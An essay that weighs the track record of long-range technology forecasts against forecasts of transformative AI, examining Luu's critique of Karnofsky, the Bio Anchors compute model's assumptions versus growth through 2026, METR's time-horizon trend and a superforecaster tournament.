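Karnofsky thinks forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, deserve much more trust than the Big Three's predictions. It seems to him that the three writers were mostly guessing casually. They gave little reasoning and no probabilities. The AI forecasts draw on surveys of hundreds of AI researchers and on reports that took Open Philanthropy's staff thousands of hours. Karnofsky and the people who wrote the reports had generally done calibration training, which teaches people to give probabilities that match how often they turn out to be right.

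Karnofsky's case doesn't depend on the newer forecasts being better, though. Someone might be unsure whether they are like Asimov's predictions, which had about an even chance of being right, or like Heinlein's, which were close to worthless. Karnofsky thinks even that person should take seriously the idea that this could be the most important century. This makes his argument harder to dismiss, since even a modest chance of so large a change would be worth preparing for. But the argument assumes that a hit rate for predictions about phones and Mars landings also applies to a much bigger claim. One reader of his post doubted this, because AI that did science far faster than people would change the world more than anything on the Big Three's lists.

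His claim about effort needs evidence that careful methods improve forecasts over decades, and there is very little. Much of the advice about probabilities comes from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, where, as Muehlhauser points out, most forecasts were for one to six months ahead. Tetlock's earlier study of experts included questions about the next 10 and 25 years, but only a few of the 10-year forecasts had come due when he published the results in 2005, so they couldn't settle whether long-range forecasting works. Muehlhauser thought accuracy fell less over three to five years than people often suppose.

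Karnofsky's own appendix includes a case where effort should have improved accuracy. *The Year 2000*, by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, was one of the most respected works of professional futurism. A later assessment found about 45% of its forecasts accurate, almost exactly what Asimov and Clarke scored by guessing. Its forecasts may have been harder, so this doesn't prove that the extra work was wasted, but it isn't evidence that the work helped.

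Muehlhauser considered Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident because he took them to be 90 to 95% sure of their forecasts. Karnofsky replies that overconfident people can still have something useful to say, and that today's forecasters at least state their uncertainty.

Luu thinks today's forecasters use much the same methods as the futurists and add probabilities afterwards, which helps only if the numbers come from understanding the subject. He also accuses Karnofsky of "rounding up", or interpreting results in favour of his conclusion. Karnofsky left out Arb's near misses, misread Armstrong's vote totals, and grouped "weakly true" with "true" when describing Kurzweil's record. Luu adds that the blogger nostalgebraist told him privately that Karnofsky's summary of a report on AI and economic growth omitted at least one of the report's major concerns.

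These errors are all in the same direction, and they are a good reason to check Karnofsky's summaries against the originals. They are weaker evidence about the forecasts, most of which other people made. To use the futurists' failures as evidence against those forecasts, Luu has to show that the forecasts depend on the same methods, and he can do that only by examining each one.

Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, shared the essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. In a reply, David Johnston defended putting probabilities on things one knows little about. He argued that if people spread their probability as evenly as their knowledge allows and get an absurd answer, they have probably left out something they already knew. He also pointed out that "chance", the standard against which Tetlock measured experts, is itself a forecast that treats every outcome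 as equally likely, and that it is hard to beat over ten years or more. On this view, stating probabilities makes a long-range forecast more honest but may not make it more accurate than an even spread.

Zach Stein-Perlman thought the record of past futurists was close to irrelevant and should change what we think of a serious, careful analysis by "only a trivial amount". He hadn't read Luu's essay and took no position on how well the futurists had done. He argued that even if they had been terrible, he could still tell whether a particular prediction was reasonable, at least on a subject he knew a lot about. Linch referred him to Luu's appendix, which argues that longtermists' work has more in common with the futurists' than with that of Tetlock's best forecasters.

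Stein-Perlman has to assume that he can recognise a bad forecast by reading it. A chip engineer reading Kurzweil in 2001 could have done so, and would have learned nothing more from Kurzweil's hit rate. Most other readers didn't know enough to judge the forecasts that way, so the record of people who had drawn similar curves would have helped them. Forecasts of transformative AI can combine neuroscience, chip manufacturing and economics, and few people know all three well enough to judge such forecasts without looking at similar forecasters' records.

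## The Bio Anchors forecast: Luu's objection and the outcome by 2026

Luu examined one AI forecast in some detail, a 2020 report known as Bio Anchors that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky cited it for a roughly 80% chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2100. Six years of data are now available to test its assumptions.

### How the model works

The report estimates when an AI developer could afford enough computation to train a transformative system. Researchers measure that computation in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

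Cotra began by estimating how many FLOP it would take to build a transformative system with the methods of 2020. Nobody knows the true number, so she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing the brain. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to the report, sets out her answers, which she called anchors.

| Anchor | What it counts | Typical estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
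|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | what one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network | training a network with the brain's processing power, over a short, medium or long horizon | 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ or 10³⁷ | 65% in all |
| Genome | the same, but with only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | what all animals' neurons have computed since the first ones | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

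The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all of these are far too low. The "horizon" is roughly how much experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It might be a second for playing a slot machine and ten years for starting a company. Cotra considered the horizon the largest uncertainty in the report.

She then projected how much computation a developer could afford. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

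The forecast is the date when the amount of computation someone can afford reaches the amount required. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the example of a training run of 10³³ FLOP, which would have cost ten quadrillion dollars in 2020, far more money than exists. As computation gets cheaper, algorithms improve and budgets grow, someone can eventually pay for such a run. Cotra used a range of requirements, so she got a probability for each year: about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

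### Luu's objection

Luu builds on a critique by nostalgebraist, who argued that the model, despite its length, mostly amounts to the assumption that Moore's law will continue. Both worry about the model's input for FLOP per dollar. The model would give a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if computers stopped improving in 2025, and an 88% chance if computation were unlimited and free. Luu thought the first figure too high and the second too low, though he said his intuition on this was no better than anyone else's.

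Between those extremes, the answer depends on how much cheaper computation gets. Cotra assumed an improvement of six orders of magnitude and treated four as conservative. Luu saw no support for either figure and complained that someone without deep knowledge of chips had pulled them from thin air. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, notes that Cotra herself considered the hardware numbers the least robust in her report, and quotes her as saying that she had neither read the chip industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed any hardware experts.

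Luu also objected to the final probability. An 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100 is plainly a guess when someone states it from intuition. If they get the same number by putting a guess into a model, it looks like a research finding but is no more reliable than the guess they put in.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* makes a more precise version of this argument. Cotra gave a range for the computation needed, but single numbers for the trends in prices, spending and algorithms. Her final probability distribution was too narrow because it left out her uncertainty about those trends. The comment also predicts slower improvement in chips than she did, which would mean a later date for AI. One reader replied that the extra uncertainty should also raise the chance of AI by 2030, since a wider range includes more early dates as well as more late ones.

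In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms people had raised, but he still found the method useful for setting rough limits on the date.

An error in Luu's first version of the argument made the model look far more fragile than it is. He wrote that six times more computation per dollar would raise the probability from 34% to 52%. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the probability was 34% with no improvement and 52% with an 864-fold (144 × 6) improvement. That is about three orders of magnitude, so each one adds roughly six percentage points. Another reader passed this on to Luu, who corrected the essay.

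The commenter disclosed that Cotra was his wife and that he might be biased. In his 2022 article, Alexander identified her fiancé as Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped with the report.

He also defended the report more generally. Raising the probability from 34% to 78% requires changing the input by seven orders of magnitude, and he thought an input that has to vary that much couldn't be the main influence on the estimate. He argued that the guess for this input wasn't arbitrary, because physics limits how good chips can get and ordinary progress makes some improvement likely, and that the guess makes little difference to the chances over the next 10 or 20 years. In his view, the estimate depends mainly on the range of horizons, which spreads the required computation over about 20 orders of magnitude.

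Alexander's 2022 experiment supports him on this. He slowed the fall in computing prices to a halving every 3.5 years, cut the cap on spending by 90%, sped up algorithmic progress and changed the weights on the anchors. Together these changes moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065, though some of them offset each other. If chips keep improving at roughly their recent rate, Luu's objection is therefore stronger against the probability for 2100 than against the median date.

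Even David Johnston, who defended stating probabilities under ignorance in his reply to Linch's post, conceded that Bio Anchors may not have divided up its uncertainty credibly. Cotra used a wide probability distribution for the computation needed, but not for prices, spending or algorithms.

### What went wrong with the forecast

Alexander revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026. He found that Cotra had forecast spending and chip prices fairly well. But she had put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, and it was about 200%.

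Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. By Alexander's figures, it grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, while Cotra had expected 3.6. The 3.6 may be a mistake, since Alexander gives the same number for the actual growth in computation alone. Cotra's own doubling times for the years after 2025 imply a factor of about 2.5 a year.

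The table shows how much this matters. Alexander puts the gap to be closed at about twelve orders of magnitude. The calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes constant growth from 2020 and ignores Cotra's limits on prices and spending.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cover 12 orders of magnitude | Date reached from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Cotra's doubling times) | 30 | 2050 |
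| 3.6 times (Alexander's figure for Cotra) | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7 times (actual growth) | 12 | 2032 |

Cotra took her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly from one study of image recognition. It found that by 2019 a program needed 44 times less computation to match the best one of 2012, a halving every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on something as broad as transformative AI. Alexander argues that the opposite happened, because matching an old image program was an easy task with few gains left to find, while the most advanced systems had plenty of room to improve. Even the study's rate, about 70% a year, would have been much too slow.

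Cotra had written that this was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. Nostalgebraist mentioned this almost in passing while arguing about Moore's law. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, writing two years after the report, also expected faster algorithmic progress, and thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed numbers for such inputs.

The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, all between about three and four times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates 16 to 60 times a year by measuring how much less compute newer systems need to match older ones. If that range is closer to the truth, Cotra's error was even larger, and in the same direction.

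Alexander probably puts too much of the blame on algorithms, though. His figures come from John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), which recalculated a later model by Tom Davidson that builds on Bio Anchors. Davidson's settings imply that the computation used in training would multiply by about 1.9 each year, but Epoch AI found that it was multiplying by four to five. So Davidson's forecast was badly wrong about computation as well as algorithms.

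Alexander also writes that Epoch AI's numbers bring the forecast from Davidson's model to 2030. In Crox's calculation, those numbers alone move full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To reach about 2030, Crox also cut the computation required from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², reasoning that AI could already automate around 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He calls that estimate hard to ground in data.

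Luu was right that a weakly supported input could spoil the forecast, but he picked the wrong input. According to Hadshar, by 2023 a dollar bought more computation than Cotra had forecast for 2025, even in her higher 2022 forecast. Luu's doubt about how far chips can improve by 2100 remains untested. It would matter less if transformative AI arrived within the next decade or so, because chips would need to improve much less.

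The error also made the forecast too late, whereas Luu had accused Karnofsky of rounding up in favour of early dates. Transformative AI has not arrived, so the judgment that the forecast was too late is based on how fast the inputs have grown. In 2022, Cotra herself moved her median to 2040.

One critic, Eliezer Yudkowsky, got the direction right. In 2021 Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, argued that Cotra's date was probably too late and that comparisons with the brain were worthless. He pointed to Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had used a similar comparison to predict human-level AI by 2010. Computers reached the expected power two years early, but human-level AI didn't follow. Yudkowsky expected a new approach to AI to outpace Cotra's forecast. According to Alexander, none had appeared by early 2026, and the existing approach had advanced faster than she expected.

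### Has METR's trend held?

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks progress more directly. It times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and works out the task length, in human time, at which each system succeeds half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that this "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It had risen from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*.

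At that rate, the best system in February 2026 would have had a time horizon of about two and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, which implies a doubling roughly every three months. Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, but METR's revised estimates also show faster growth. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with 3.3-fold on the original trend.

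Growth has stayed exponential, but anyone who extrapolated the original rate would have guessed too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that allowed for some acceleration and predicted 24 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, and even a doubling every seven months from there would give more than 30 hours by December.

The longest time horizons are the least certain. The same forecaster warns against taking the 12 hours literally, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, so METR had to add longer ones. This uncertainty could change the 12-hour figure considerably, but only a very large error would bring it down to two and a half hours.

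The trend may also depend on growth in computation, which can't continue indefinitely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that this growth has probably been driving the trend, and that time horizons could grow more slowly if computation does. The argument leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up its own development enough to make up the difference.

### Did experts forecast better than generalists?

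Luu thinks good forecasts come from detailed knowledge of a field. A Forecasting Research Institute tournament partly tests this. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters (generalists with strong records on other questions) and 89 experts on existential risks forecast, among other things, several inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into that model.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
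|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Spending on it doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Computation needed halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050 | about 2090 |

By mid-2023 a training run had cost more than the superforecasters expected any run to cost by the end of 2024. Their answers imply that the largest run would cost only about $300 million in 2050. Crox estimates that spending has actually grown about 2.5 times a year, which would raise the cost of a run from $35 million to more than $300 million in less than two and a half years. Many of the forecasters had started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier.

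The superforecasters were closer than Cotra on algorithmic progress, the subject she had studied least, though their question covered only image recognition. She was closer on chip prices, but they were predicting retail prices, while she allowed for the discounts that large companies get. Knowing about those discounts is the sort of detailed knowledge Luu has in mind, but Cotra was no more a chip specialist than they were.

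The tournament provides little evidence about the views of AI specialists, because too few of them answered these questions for Hadshar to analyse separately. The experts as a whole, who included specialists in biosecurity, nuclear weapons and climate change, tended to give forecasts closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters did. Their median answers still gave similar results in Cotra's model.

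The experts were no more consistent. They gave a 16% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 10% chance that it would by 2100. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, giving 3.75% and 3%.
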